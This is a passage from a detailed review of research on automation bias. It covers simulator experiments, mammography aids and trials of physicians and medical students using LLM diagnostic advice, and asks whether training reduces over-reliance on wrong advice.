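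Clinicians may learn this lesson much more slowly at work. In AutoCAMS, a fault that the aid misses drives a reading out of range within minutes, but a cancer that the software leaves unmarked may not be found until the next screening round, and the reader may never hear of it. Several readers in the 2004 mammography experiment did not notice that the software was missing more cancers than usual. If clinicians rarely learn of omissions on the job, training has to expose them to omissions, and someone has to tell them afterwards what they missed.

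The training with missed faults did not reduce commission errors. At the fourteenth and last fault, the aid named the wrong cause, and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the two groups. On the first nine faults, both groups had opened about 60% of the readings relevant to checking the aid's diagnoses. The students had learned that the alarm could fail to sound and watched for that, but they had not concluded that a diagnosis might be wrong when the alarm did sound.

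The comparison of commission errors is imperfect because the untrained students had already met two misses at work by the last fault. It does show that most people accepted a false diagnosis even after experiencing misses, whether in training or minutes earlier. The comparison of checking on the first nine faults, which came before any failure at work, points the same way. But the groups were small. With 17 commission errors among 23 people, even rates of 92% in one group and 55% in the other would not have been significantly different. The experiment could therefore have missed a moderate benefit, although the nearly equal rates observed don't suggest one.

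People who trained on false diagnoses got better at checking diagnoses, and people who trained on missed faults got better at watching for missed faults. Bahner and colleagues conclude that operators distinguish between the functions of a single device and trust each according to its own record. They note that Muir and Moray (1996) found instead that distrust spread from one function to another, so the question is not settled. If distrust does stay with the function that failed, that is partly good judgment, because someone who has seen faultless diagnoses and unreliable alarms has good reason to rely on the diagnoses and watch for faults the alarms miss.

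A training session in which the alarms fail but every diagnosis is correct gives trainees evidence that the diagnoses are sound. If the real software also makes wrong diagnoses, leaving them out of the session misleads trainees, even though each case was realistic. Bahner and colleagues therefore recommend that training include failures of every function. None of their experiments tested such a course, and trainees who see everything fail might become generally suspicious instead of learning to check the alarms and the diagnoses separately.

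Clinical software usually has several functions in this sense. Practice with false marks could teach a radiologist to question a mammography aid's marks without making her search unmarked images any more carefully. This may have happened to the readers in the 2004 experiment. Practice cases for clinicians should at least include both false alarms and misses.

### One failure during the work itself

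In the AutoCAMS experiment whose commission errors the previous section described, Reichenbach and colleagues tested whether one early failure of the aid protects people against a later one of the same kind. They randomly assigned 88 engineering students, who had all passed a test of finding faults without the aid, to four groups of 22. In two of the groups, the aid's first diagnosis of the session was false. Every group then received either five correct diagnoses in half an hour or 20 in two hours, followed by a false one. The table shows how many students followed this last diagnosis.

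| Correct diagnoses before the last one | No earlier failure | Earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both groups combined | 9 of 44 (20.4%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

The combined difference is the strongest evidence in this literature that experiencing computer failures reduces commission errors, not just complacency. It is only narrowly statistically significant, and would not have been if one more student who had experienced an earlier computer failure had followed the false diagnosis.

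Almost all of the difference comes from the shorter session. After 20 correct diagnoses, the group of students who had experienced an early failure made two errors, compared with three in the other group. Reichenbach and colleagues report that the number of correct diagnoses had no significant effect on errors overall, and with counts this low, the contrast between the two sessions could be chance. Even so, the error counts are not good evidence that the protection lasts even two hours.

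The logs give more encouraging evidence of how long the effect lasts. Over the two-hour session, students who had experienced the early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to check a diagnosis, while the others opened 92.0%. The gap was significant and did not narrow noticeably during the session. In this task, those who checked more did not take significantly longer to decide.

Reichenbach and colleagues explain the results with two feedback loops. When advice is correct, the user trusts the aid more and checks it less, and because nothing bad follows, the user learns that checking was unnecessary. When advice turns out to be wrong, trust falls and checking increases. The researchers expected one failure to outweigh many successes, and participants' trust ratings supported this. It took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for a single early failure.

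Their data support the first loop only in part. Students who had not met an early failure trusted the aid more as it kept being right, but they didn't check it any less over the two hours, and a longer run of correct diagnoses did not make them more likely to follow the false one. Perhaps carelessness takes longer to develop. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that such effects usually build up over months or years, which a laboratory study has to compress into hours. Their participants also knew they were in an experiment and had recently been told to cross-check.

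The early failure in this experiment happened during the working session rather than in training, so the result may not carry over to a course. The students saw the aid fail on the task they were doing, on the same day and in the same room as the later failure. A clinician who sees an error in a classroom may regard it as an example chosen by the instructor, and still think the software is as reliable as before when they go back to it. The training experiment with missed faults partly reduces this concern, because its students applied what they had learned in practice to the test, but the practice and the test were in a single session.

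The evidence in the simulator was also unusually clear. The readings always contradicted a false diagnosis, so a student who checked them properly could be certain that the aid was wrong. A radiologist who searches an image again after a doubtful prompt may still not know whether to recall the woman. Experiencing the aid's failures can motivate clinicians to check, but it cannot by itself teach them to interpret what they find.

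### What the lesson costs in trust

A fall in trust does harm only when people start to reject correct advice or spend more time checking than the errors justify.

In the simulator, trust and behaviour changed at different rates. By the end of the two-hour session, the students who had experienced an early failure had regained roughly the trust they began with, though it never reached that of the students who had not. Their checking stayed close to complete throughout. A hospital that gave its staff a trust questionnaire some weeks after a course could therefore conclude that the effect had disappeared even though staff were still checking more than before. Staff might also say that they distrust the software but accept whatever it displays, as Skitka's undergraduates did.

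If the figure of 20 correct diagnoses applied elsewhere, software that was wrong more than about once in 20 cases would keep its users' trust below the starting level, because each error would come before they had recovered from the last. The figure comes from the average ratings of 22 students in one simulated task, so it is too weak a basis for calculating a training schedule. It does suggest, however, that the same course could have a lasting effect on users of software that errs often and a brief one on users of software that errs rarely.

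The AutoCAMS reports don't show whether experiencing failures makes people reject correct advice. In the experiment with 56 students, those who had the aid diagnosed about 100% of the faults correctly when its advice was right, so the warning had not discouraged them from following good advice. Neither Reichenbach and colleagues nor Manzey and colleagues report this figure for students who had experienced an early failure. Without it, we can't calculate those students' discrimination and response bias, and part of their improvement could be due to extra suspicion.

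The early failure lowered the rate of following wrong advice by about 16 percentage points. If it also raised the rate of rejecting correct advice by even one point, total errors would fall only where more than about 6% of the advice was wrong. The increase may have been small in the simulator, because the students opened more of the evidence, and the evidence agreed with the aid when the aid was right. In a clinic, where evidence is often ambiguous and a second look can leave the doctor undecided, lower trust could more easily lead the doctor to reject good advice.

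### Whether training can prevent automation bias

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) state in their review that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". People who cite this sentence could easily take it to mean that training is useless. The table lists the results relevant to this claim.

| Preparation | Participants | Commission errors | Omission errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson about automation bias | Students | Fewer | No reduction |
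| Lesson about automation bias | Professional aircrews | No reduction | No reduction |
| False diagnoses in training | Students | Checking improved, effect on errors uncertain | Not tested, but no extra watching in quiet periods |
| Missed faults in training | Engineering students | No reduction | 18% at the first miss, against 80% |
| False diagnosis early in the work | Engineering students | 4.5%, against 20.4% | Not tested |

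If preventing these errors means that trained people no longer make them, no method in the table has prevented either one. No single method has reduced both. After training on missed faults, two of the 11 students still overlooked the next one. In the experiment with an early false diagnosis, two students followed a second false diagnosis even though they had seen the aid make a mistake earlier the same day.

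If the sentence means that training makes no difference, it is wrong about students. The lesson in the crew experiment had reduced commission errors ten years before the review appeared, and students who saw the computer miss faults in training made about three quarters fewer omission errors the next time it missed one. Manzey does not seem to have believed that training makes no difference. He co-wrote both the review and the 2012 paper, and the latter suggests that direct experience of failures may be an effective countermeasure and that designers of training should take it into account.

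The verdict also groups training with instructions, although they have performed differently. Instructions have been disappointing, since warned students followed false advice in large numbers in both the NASA task and AutoCAMS, and the lesson that helped students did not help aircrews. Direct experience of failure has a better record, but researchers have tested it on far fewer people, and all of the AutoCAMS participants were students in one laboratory. In that laboratory, commission error rates among participants who had only been warned ranged from about 20% to about 74%, depending on the details of the experiment. Designers can't use any of these rates, or the size of the reductions, to forecast results for clinicians.

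A course that halved commission errors would be worth running if it did not lead staff to reject too much good advice. But half the errors would remain, so the course would not justify removing a second reader or a pharmacist's review. The case for relying on a course is weaker still for omission errors, because the only method in the table that reduced them was practice with missed faults, in an experiment with 23 engineering students.

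## What trials with clinicians and medical students have found

A limited search of PubMed and arXiv found no trial that randomly assigned clinicians or medical students to training or no training and then tested both groups with wrong advice. Such a trial may exist, but without one we can't estimate how much training reduces over-reliance in medicine. The available trials answer parts of the question by measuring how much wrong advice misleads physicians who have taken a course, how much good advice helps them, and how plausible errors affect students.

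Most of these trials used a large language model (LLM), the kind of software behind ChatGPT. Unlike an alert or a mark on an image, an LLM usually gives reasons for its diagnosis, and it can write wrong reasons as fluently as right ones. Sánchez considers it plausible that this fluency makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested the idea directly.

### Physicians with 20 hours of training

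The most frequently cited trial on this question is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, which Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025 and published in NEJM AI in 2026. They recruited 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour AI literacy course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

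Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, using conventional reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive recommendations without planted errors and the other 22 to receive a set with errors planted in three of the six. According to the trial's registration, in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were meant to be subtle and clinically significant, but identifiable by a trained doctor. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations.

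Three assessors scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians who received error-free advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval in the preprint, 8.3 to 19.7). For the top diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, and the adjusted gap was 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6 in the preprint).

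These two outcomes overlap because the reasoning score depends mainly on whether the physician named the right disease. In the scoring scheme reproduced in MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the most accurate top diagnosis earned 18 points and a reasonable alternative earned 9, while each plausible diagnosis, correct finding or suitable next step earned at most 1. An earlier plan, in AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave the top diagnosis at most 2 points, the same as one fully correct supporting finding. Under that plan, a physician who weighed the evidence well but chose the wrong disease would have lost few points, so the gap between the groups might have been quite different.

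The score of 76.1% probably means that physicians got the top diagnosis right in close to 76.1% of cases, even though reasonable alternatives earned half marks. The preprint gives standard deviations of 42.5 and 28.9 points for the two groups. If every answer had earned either full marks or nothing, they would have been about 42.7 and 29.3, so half marks must have been rare. Physicians with flawed advice therefore missed the best diagnosis in roughly 24% of cases, compared with about 10% for the others.

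Both averages include three cases in which the two groups had equally good advice. If all the harm occurred in the three cases with flawed advice, the gap in the reasoning score on those cases was about 28 points, double the average gap of 14 points. That assumption could be wrong in either direction. Physicians who spotted one error might have checked the remaining recommendations more carefully, or might have spent so long on the cases with flawed advice that they did worse on the others. Doubling the gap in the unadjusted scores for the top diagnosis gives about 29 points, which would mean that physicians given flawed advice still chose the best diagnosis in about 62% of those cases.

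Some of those physicians avoided the errors because they never opened the recommendations. If 70% of them consulted GPT-4o on the flawed cases, and the advice made no difference to the rest, reasoning scores among those who consulted it fell by about 40 points rather than 28. This estimate is even rougher, but it suggests that the trial's average understates how much wrong advice harms the reasoning of physicians who read it.

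The trial cannot show whether the course helped, because all 44 physicians had taken it. The 14-point loss measures only the harm from wrong advice after training. The course would have halved the harm if untrained physicians would have lost 28 points, but achieved nothing if they too would have lost 14. It could even have increased reliance, because it also taught physicians how to get more out of the software. Physicians who complete 20 hours of instruction on LLMs may also be keener on them than their colleagues.

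People nevertheless cite the trial as proof that training fails. In the newsletter *AI-Rx*, Patel concludes from it that automation bias "isn't an education problem." Both groups had AI advice, so the 14 points don't measure a reduction from exposure to AI, although Patel describes them that way. The comparison group's advice was right, so the gap combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. A group with no advice might have scored between the two groups, or below both.

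### Whether the machine matters

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) object that the trial's result resembles the effect of any wrong information, and argue that the goal should be calibrated trust. The experiment Sánchez describes gives the first point some support, because the supposed source of the wrong advice made little difference. Qazi and colleagues had no group that received the planted errors from a colleague or a textbook, so they could not show that physicians followed the errors because they came from a machine.

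Hospitals still have reason to train clinicians despite this objection, because following a wrong diagnosis harms the patient whatever its source, and one piece of software can repeat the same mistake to every clinician who uses it. The objection matters more for what hospitals teach. If physicians follow a chatbot for much the same reasons they follow a confident colleague, a lecture on how LLMs work addresses the wrong cause. Practice in checking a proposed diagnosis against the facts of the case would be more useful, and would also help when the bad advice comes from a person.

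Appropriate reliance comes from calibrated trust, the attitude of relying on advice as far as its accuracy justifies. The average scores in the Pakistani trial can't show whether physicians had this attitude, because the scores don't separate accepting correct advice from rejecting wrong advice.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) comes closer to measuring calibration, although it did not test training. 46 physicians answered cases without an LLM and then with one, giving 736 pairs of answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They adopted the LLM's answer 64.3% of the time when only the LLM was right, and kept their own answer 64.6% of the time when only they had been right, though the confidence interval for the second figure is wide (51.0% to 78.4%).

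These physicians were more open to advice, right or wrong, than the people in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed. A course that made both groups more sceptical could help the physicians and harm the others. A hospital would need to know how readily its own staff accept advice before deciding whether to make them more or less sceptical.

The physicians were much more likely to accept an LLM's answer when it carried a supporting citation:

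| LLM's answer | Adopted right advice | Followed wrong advice | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supporting citation | 34% | 8% | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Supporting citation | 77% | 65% | 0.35 | −0.56 |

The last two columns show discrimination and response bias, calculated from the published percentages. The values are approximate because the right and wrong advice concerned different cases. They suggest that a citation made physicians more willing to accept any answer and worse at telling good answers from bad. However, the researchers seem to have sorted the answers by citation instead of adding citations at random, so the cited and uncited answers may also have differed in other ways. Still, a course that taught clinicians to look for a citation could make over-reliance worse. A citation helps clinicians verify an answer only if they open the source and check whether it supports the answer.

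Qazi's group does not seem to disagree about the goal. Its later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, was not a reply to the objection, but it describes good collaboration as matching scrutiny to the accuracy of the LLM's recommendations.

### What trained physicians gain from good advice

According to *Human-AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models*, a summary of another 2026 article by Rodman and Zwaan, a better way to evaluate these systems is to ask whether clinician and software together reason better than the clinician alone. The trial with planted errors doesn't allow this comparison, because nobody in it worked without AI advice, but an earlier trial by the same group does.

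*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial that enrolled 60 licensed physicians in Pakistan between December 2024 and May 2025, 58 of whom completed it. All of them were first trained in AI, including how to recognise when it gets things wrong. The training lasted 20 hours, according to the researchers' university, LUMS. The researchers then randomly assigned the physicians to use either GPT-4o plus conventional resources or conventional resources alone. The physicians had 75 minutes for up to six vignettes, and the researchers planted no errors.

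Physicians with GPT-4o scored 71.4% per case, compared with 42.6% for those without it, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). They spent a little over ten minutes on each case, about as long as the physicians without GPT-4o, so they do not seem to have used it simply to finish sooner. That fits poorly with the idea that people rely on advice mainly to save effort, although the generous time limit gave them little reason to hurry.

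The LLM on its own scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who were using it. Some physicians may have rejected correct advice, asked worse questions than the researchers did, or left some of the LLM's reasoning out of their answers. Whatever the reason, the course had not taught them to make full use of good output. But LUMS reports that physicians outperformed the LLM in 31% of cases, so copying it every time would not have been the best policy either. Qazi attributes these cases to red flags and contextual details that the LLM seems to have missed. A course that taught physicians to recognise such cases could help them both accept correct advice and reject wrong advice.

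The trial randomised access to the software and gave all participants the training, so it shows what GPT-4o adds for trained physicians. Its abstract concludes that the result shows a critical need for AI education, and the university's notice calls training in critical evaluation essential. Both may be right, but the trial can't support the claim that training works. The later trial also can't support the claim that training is ineffective.

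In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 physicians in family, internal or emergency medicine did not diagnose significantly better with an LLM than with conventional resources alone. Training may not explain the difference between that null result and the 27.5-point gain in Pakistan, because the physicians, health systems and software versions also differed. The Pakistani physicians without GPT-4o scored only 42.6%, which left plenty of room for improvement.

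Even trials by the same group are hard to compare. Physicians with unaltered GPT-4o advice scored 71.4% in the earlier trial and 84.9% in the later one, a difference that could come from the cases, the scoring or the way physicians received the advice. If physicians in the later trial scored about 57% on the flawed cases (84.9 minus 28), they did better with wrong advice than the earlier group did with no advice, but the same differences between the trials could explain that result.

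### Students who meet plausible errors

Medical students are an obvious group for a trial of training because they have less knowledge to help them catch a mistake, and because medical schools can teach a whole year group the same course. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, came close to running one. They gave second-year medical students an introductory lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then a diagnostic case on a web application. The students ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted an AI chatbot, and then ranked them again.

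Of 185 students, 65 became more accurate after using the chatbot, 26 became less accurate, and 94 did not change. Overall accuracy improved significantly, most of all among students who had done badly before. Part of that pattern would appear on any second attempt, because students with low first scores have more room to improve and less room to decline than students with high ones. No students reranked the diagnoses without the chatbot, so the experiment can't separate the chatbot's effect from the effect of a second look.

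Hayden and colleagues also asked students how much the chatbot had influenced their reasoning. Students whose accuracy rose and students whose accuracy fell both reported more influence than those whose accuracy stayed the same. They could apparently tell that the chatbot had changed their minds, but not whether the change was for the better. Instructors who ask students to reflect on how much an AI swayed them will therefore learn little about over-reliance unless the students also find out the right answer.

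After the lecture, about one student in seven ended up with a worse answer than they started with. Without a group that skipped the lecture, we don't know whether that is fewer than usual. Hayden and colleagues recommend combining coursework on AI and its limits with practice cases and a faculty-led debriefing. The proposal is sensible, and asking students to commit to a ranking first gives the debriefing something concrete to discuss, but the pilot did not test whether this training makes students better at rejecting wrong advice.

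A trial by Teng and colleagues, described in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026), provides more evidence about the harm itself. It randomly assigned 111 pre-clinical students to have no LLM, reliable LLM explanations, or explanations that sounded authoritative but were wrong. All of the students answered 25 multiple-choice questions based on clinical vignettes, in the style of the US medical licensing examination.

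Students given misleading explanations did significantly worse than those given no help. This comparison, which Qazi and colleagues lacked, shows that plausible errors can leave people worse off than no advice. Correct explanations produced no measurable improvement, even though experts had verified them. This pattern may be specific to students at this stage answering examination questions, since the physicians in Pakistan gained a great deal from GPT-4o.

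The LLM also made students more confident. Those who received misleading explanations tended to be confident whether their answers were right or wrong. A persuasive wrong explanation can remove the doubt that should prompt a check, which weakens the common advice to check the software when you feel unsure. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports a similar result in clinicians diagnosing autism with an AI aid. They were 62.5% accurate when its suggestion was right and 40.0% when it was wrong, but their confidence did not track the aid's accuracy. Routinely checking every case, or cases selected by clinical risk, doesn't depend on the user noticing doubt.

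Ong and colleagues contrast Teng's trial with a study by Xin and colleagues that had more encouraging results. Xin and colleagues surveyed 372 senior medical students over 12 months of clinical rotations, during which the students used image-interpretation and decision support software under the supervision of experienced clinicians. Students who engaged more with the software later reported higher AI literacy, and those with higher AI literacy reported more critical thinking. Ong and colleagues suggest that supervision may explain why AI seemed to help these students and harm those in Teng's trial.

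That may be so, but the two studies measured different things. Xin and colleagues relied on students' own reports, which did not predict behaviour well among the school students in Estonia. Xin and colleagues also did not assign anyone to use the software more or less, so students who were already interested and thoughtful may have sought it out. Their result is a reason to test whether students catch more errors after supervised practice with planted ones, but it does not show whether they do.

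### Warnings, seniority and other substitutes for a course

The closest that researchers have come to a trial of training in medical students is a randomised trial of warnings, which *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students* summarises. Kıyak and colleagues gave students diagnostic feedback attributed to ChatGPT. Standard warnings that ChatGPT can be wrong did not meaningfully change what the students did.

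The students gave the feedback significantly less weight than people usually give to advice. Kıyak and colleagues therefore propose a credibility threshold, below which further warnings have little effect because people already discount the source. If they are right, the trial provides little evidence about clinicians who trust their software, for whom a warning might still lower reliance. The trial also measured weight of advice, which doesn't distinguish healthy caution from the rejection of correct feedback.

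These students probably already knew most of what the warnings told them. In the Saudi survey that summarises the trial, 75% of healthcare students acknowledged that LLMs may give incorrect information, and 72% said they would not blindly trust it. The survey presents these figures as reassuring, but Skitka's undergraduates held much the same belief about their monitoring aid, and it did little to protect them.

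In some studies, "training" means clinical seniority. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation of breast imaging decisions with 20 radiology residents at two levels of training. The odds of automation bias were about a tenth as high at the senior level (odds ratio 0.09), though the researchers caution that this needs to be confirmed in larger groups. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers.

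These results agree with the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. They don't show that a course on AI would also reduce it. Years of clinical work give people the knowledge to see that a suggestion doesn't fit the patient, and a few hours on the limits of software can't replace that knowledge. If anything, the results suggest that some of the teaching time for junior staff should go to the clinical task itself, especially the kinds of case the software handles poorly.

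### What the reviews add

Reviews do not make up for the missing trial. The best known in medicine is a systematic review by Goddard and colleagues (2012), which centred on clinical decision support. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises it as documenting how often automation bias occurs, what affects it and what may reduce it. The review appeared ten years before ChatGPT, so a medical school can't use it to judge whether a course on LLMs works. In 2022, Passi and Vorvoreanu reviewed about 60 studies of over-reliance on AI, focusing on people's tendency to adopt its advice without adequately checking it.

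Later papers that draw on this literature usually mention training as one of several possible remedies. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, a paper on software that outlines tumours and organs and plans radiation doses, lists training users on how reliable the software is in specific situations, along with explaining the AI's reasoning, displaying its uncertainty and emphasising human accountability. Not all of these remedies are proven. The evidence on accountability, for example, is mixed even in simulated cockpits.

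Training on situation-specific reliability deserves more attention. It teaches clinicians where a particular system does well and where it does badly, so that they check it more in some cases and less in others. General warnings tend to lower trust in all advice, whereas specific knowledge could help clinicians tell good advice from bad, because it gives them a reason to treat two similar-looking suggestions differently. In the spacecraft simulator, people learned to distrust the function that had failed, which suggests that they can keep such distinctions in mind. But this training requires reliable local data on where the software errs, and it would help little with errors that follow no pattern.

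### The trial that is missing

Each of the main studies has some, but not all, of the features that a trial of training needs. The table includes the Estonian experiment on school students because it had an untrained group.

| Study | Participants | Compared trained with untrained people | Planted wrong advice | Had a comparison without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues, later trial | 44 physicians | No | Yes | No |
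| Qazi and colleagues, earlier trial | 58 physicians | No | No | Yes |
| Hayden and colleagues | 185 medical students | No | None reported | Students' own first answers |
| Teng and colleagues | 111 medical students | No | Yes | Yes |
| Puppart and Aru | 36 school students | Yes | Yes | No |

The missing trial might need only a little over 100 physicians, somewhat more than twice as many as Qazi and colleagues recruited. This assumes that untrained physicians choose the best diagnosis in 62% of flawed cases, roughly the figure for the trained physicians in Pakistan, and that a course raises this to 76%, which would halve the gap. An 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual level of significance would require about 160 flawed cases in each group, or a little over 50 physicians per group with three flawed cases each. The trial would need more physicians if they differed a lot in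 how readily they follow advice, because three answers from one person would then carry less information than answers from three people.

A trial of that size could detect a large effect on commission errors. It would need many more cases to show that the course had not made physicians reject correct advice, since even a small rise in those rejections matters. It would not measure omission errors unless some cases contained a problem that the software failed to mention. All five studies in the table gave people an answer to judge, so none tested whether people would keep looking for problems when the software had raised no concern.

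## Why trained people still miss errors

Clinicians who keep searching after the software has raised no concern have to fit this around other work, and they will nearly always find nothing. Knowing about automation bias gives them a reason to search, but it doesn't give them more time or attention to do so.

### Competing tasks

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave people a flight simulation in which they steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system watched the engine gauges. They also had to catch any engine fault that the automation missed. They detected 33% of these missed faults when the automation's reliability stayed the same throughout, and 82% when it kept switching between high and low. People whose only task was to monitor the gauges detected nearly all of them.

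The faults were therefore easy enough to see, and people missed them because they were attending to something else. A course can warn clinicians about this, but they will return to the same phone calls and patients on the ward. The difference between constant and variable reliability suggests that people divide their attention according to how a system has been behaving. Clinicians have little reason to keep watching software that errs at a low, steady rate.

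Competing tasks can't be the whole explanation. Lyell and colleagues note that automation bias has also appeared in some single tasks, although they say the prevailing view in human-factors research is that it occurs only when people have several. The radiologists in the mammography experiments only had to read images, and wrong advice still misled them.

Lyell and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of verifying the automation may explain why some single tasks produce automation bias and others don't. They cite an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo in which people did worse when monitoring plain numbers, whose critical values they had to remember, than when monitoring gauges with the danger zone marked. Much clinical checking is like monitoring the plain numbers, because the clinician has to remember what a normal result would look like for the patient.

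### Rare failures

The automation in these experiments usually failed often enough for people to expect failures, but Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) had it fail only once per session. People were less likely to notice the failure when it came late in the session, and when they had other tasks to do.

Software failures can be far rarer in clinical work than in the 2004 experiment, where readers met nine in 60 cases. If 6 in 1,000 women screened have cancer and the software leaves 10% of cancers unmarked, as in the earlier screening figures, about one woman in 1,670 has a cancer that the software has missed. A radiologist who reads 40 mammograms a day would meet such a case about once every 42 working days.

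Suppose a radiologist comes back from a course and spends a week carefully searching every image the software left unmarked. She will probably find no missed cancer, because there was probably none to find. She can't tell from that week, or from most later weeks, whether her careful searching was worthwhile, so she has to keep up the habit she learned in training with almost no reinforcement from experience.

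### Looking without taking in

Some people open the evidence and still follow the wrong advice. In the spacecraft experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, five of the 11 participants who accepted the last false diagnosis had opened all the readings they needed, and the other six had skipped some. The simulation stopped as soon as a participant accepted or rejected that diagnosis, and the researchers then asked which readings the participant had opened and what those readings showed.

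Four of the five could not answer correctly. Three said the nitrogen flow had been normal, when it had been much lower, which pointed to a specific fault. The fourth could not recall how two readings were related, although, according to the log, this person had looked at both. Only one of the 11 knew what all the contradictory readings showed and followed the diagnosis anyway, and he could not clearly explain why. Among the 77 participants who rejected the false diagnosis, only four could not recall the readings they had checked.

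Reichenbach and colleagues describe this as looking but not seeing: people still open the evidence as usual but stop paying attention to it. Five cases are too few to show how common this is. The questions also came after the decision, so some participants may have noticed the low flow and later remembered it as normal because that fitted the diagnosis they had accepted.

Either way, training people to open the evidence would not have helped these five, because they had already opened it. Missing an error despite opening the evidence is a particular risk with drilled routines, because practice makes the steps of a check quicker and more automatic, and so easier to complete while thinking about something else.

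### Knowing the rule and breaking it

In the 1998 cockpit study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, every professional pilot who received a false engine fire warning in a simulator shut down the engine. The pilots said afterwards that the warning alone would not justify a shutdown, so they knew the rule that should have prevented the error. But 67% of them remembered other signs of a fire that had not been present.

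If those pilots believed that a second instrument had confirmed the fire, they may have thought they were following the rule. More teaching about the need for confirmation would not help someone who is sure they already have it. However, the researchers asked about the evidence only after the event, so some pilots may have acted on the warning alone and formed the memory of a second confirmation later, to make sense of what they had done.

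A pilot who ignores a real engine fire may lose the aircraft, so shutting down the engine could have seemed the safer mistake. The medical students in the prescribing experiment faced no emergency. Lyell and colleagues had told them to follow the drug reference, which they could open directly from an alert, if it disagreed with the alert. The students still withheld the safe medicine in 64% of the scenarios with a false alert.

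Students who overrode an alert had to give a reason. Many of those who overrode a false alert cited the drug reference, for instance writing that it listed no such interaction. Others wrote that the patient took the medicine regularly, or named the condition it was meant to treat. Students also gave these last two reasons for overriding correct alerts, and so prescribed a medicine that the patient should not have had. A patient's regular medicine can still be dangerous in combination with a new one, so these two reasons do not help distinguish false alerts from correct ones. The students who gave them had rejected the software's advice without verifying it.

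### The price of checking

Checking also takes time, and a clinician who skips a check may be making a reasonable choice. Suppose a clinician receives software advice on 40 cases a day, each check takes three minutes, and 2% of the advice is wrong. Checking everything takes 120 minutes a day, and an average of 0.8 items a day are wrong, so the clinician spends 150 minutes on checks per wrong item.

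Preventing an error takes longer. If the clinician would have rejected half of the wrong items without a deliberate check, and a check exposes 80% of the others, each error prevented takes 150 / (0.5 × 0.8) = 375 minutes, or more than six hours. If clinicians are taught to check everything but the hospital leaves their workload unchanged, most will have to choose which checks to skip.

Each check may take longer than three minutes with some software. Sánchez points out that a doctor can quickly check a mark on an image by looking at the marked area, but checking a language model's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one independently. If each check took ten minutes, about as long as physicians in the first Pakistani trial spent on a whole case, 40 checks would take nearly seven hours.

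#### When sparse checking is rational

Neville Moray, a human-factors researcher, argued that people who rarely check a reliable system may be behaving rationally. Someone who monitors several things can attend to only one at a time, so the best strategy is to check each as often as is justified by its failure rate and how serious a failure would be. Under this strategy, a very reliable system should get few checks. Even someone who follows it perfectly will miss some failures, because they will happen while that person is properly attending to something else.

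To show that someone was complacent, an evaluator therefore has to work out how much checking the system's reliability warranted and show that the person did less. A missed failure alone doesn't show this, yet many experiments on complacency report only how many failures people missed. If Moray is right, some trained clinicians who stop checking may remember the lesson but have weighed it against their other work.

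Whether they have weighed it correctly depends on how much harm an error would do. In the example, checking every case is worthwhile if preventing an average error is worth more than 375 minutes of the clinician's time. That would easily be true for a potentially lethal prescription, but not for a slightly inaccurate measurement that doesn't change the treatment. The clinician also does the work of checking while the patient suffers most of the harm from an error, so a tired clinician may check much less than the patient would want.

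Sparse checking also fails when the clinician misjudges how often the software errs, and checking less makes this misjudgment harder to correct. A clinician who checks four random cases a day makes 80 checks in a month of 20 working days. About 16 wrong items arrive in that month, but there is a 20% chance that the clinician checks none of them. A clinician who finds no errors that month might reasonably check even less in the next one, and could then take a long time to notice if an update or a change in the patients made the software worse.

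An average error rate can also hide the cases where checking is most useful. Suppose four of the 40 daily cases are of a kind the software handles badly, and its advice is wrong 11% of the time on those and 1% of the time on the other 36. The overall error rate is still 2%.

| Cases checked each day | Minutes of checking | Wrong items met per day | Minutes per wrong item |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 120 | 0.80 | 150 |
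| 4 chosen at random | 12 | 0.08 | 150 |
| The 4 risky cases | 12 | 0.44 | 27 |
| The other 36 | 108 | 0.36 | 300 |

A clinician who knows which cases are risky will see more than half of the wrong items by checking for 12 minutes a day. This is still sparse checking, and it fits Moray's argument better than random checking does. But it requires the clinician to know where the software errs, and it leaves 45% of the wrong items unchecked.

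#### When checking is cheap

The effort of checking explains missed errors better on a busy ward than in the experiments. The students in the prescribing experiment could easily look up a medicine, but most still followed the false alerts.

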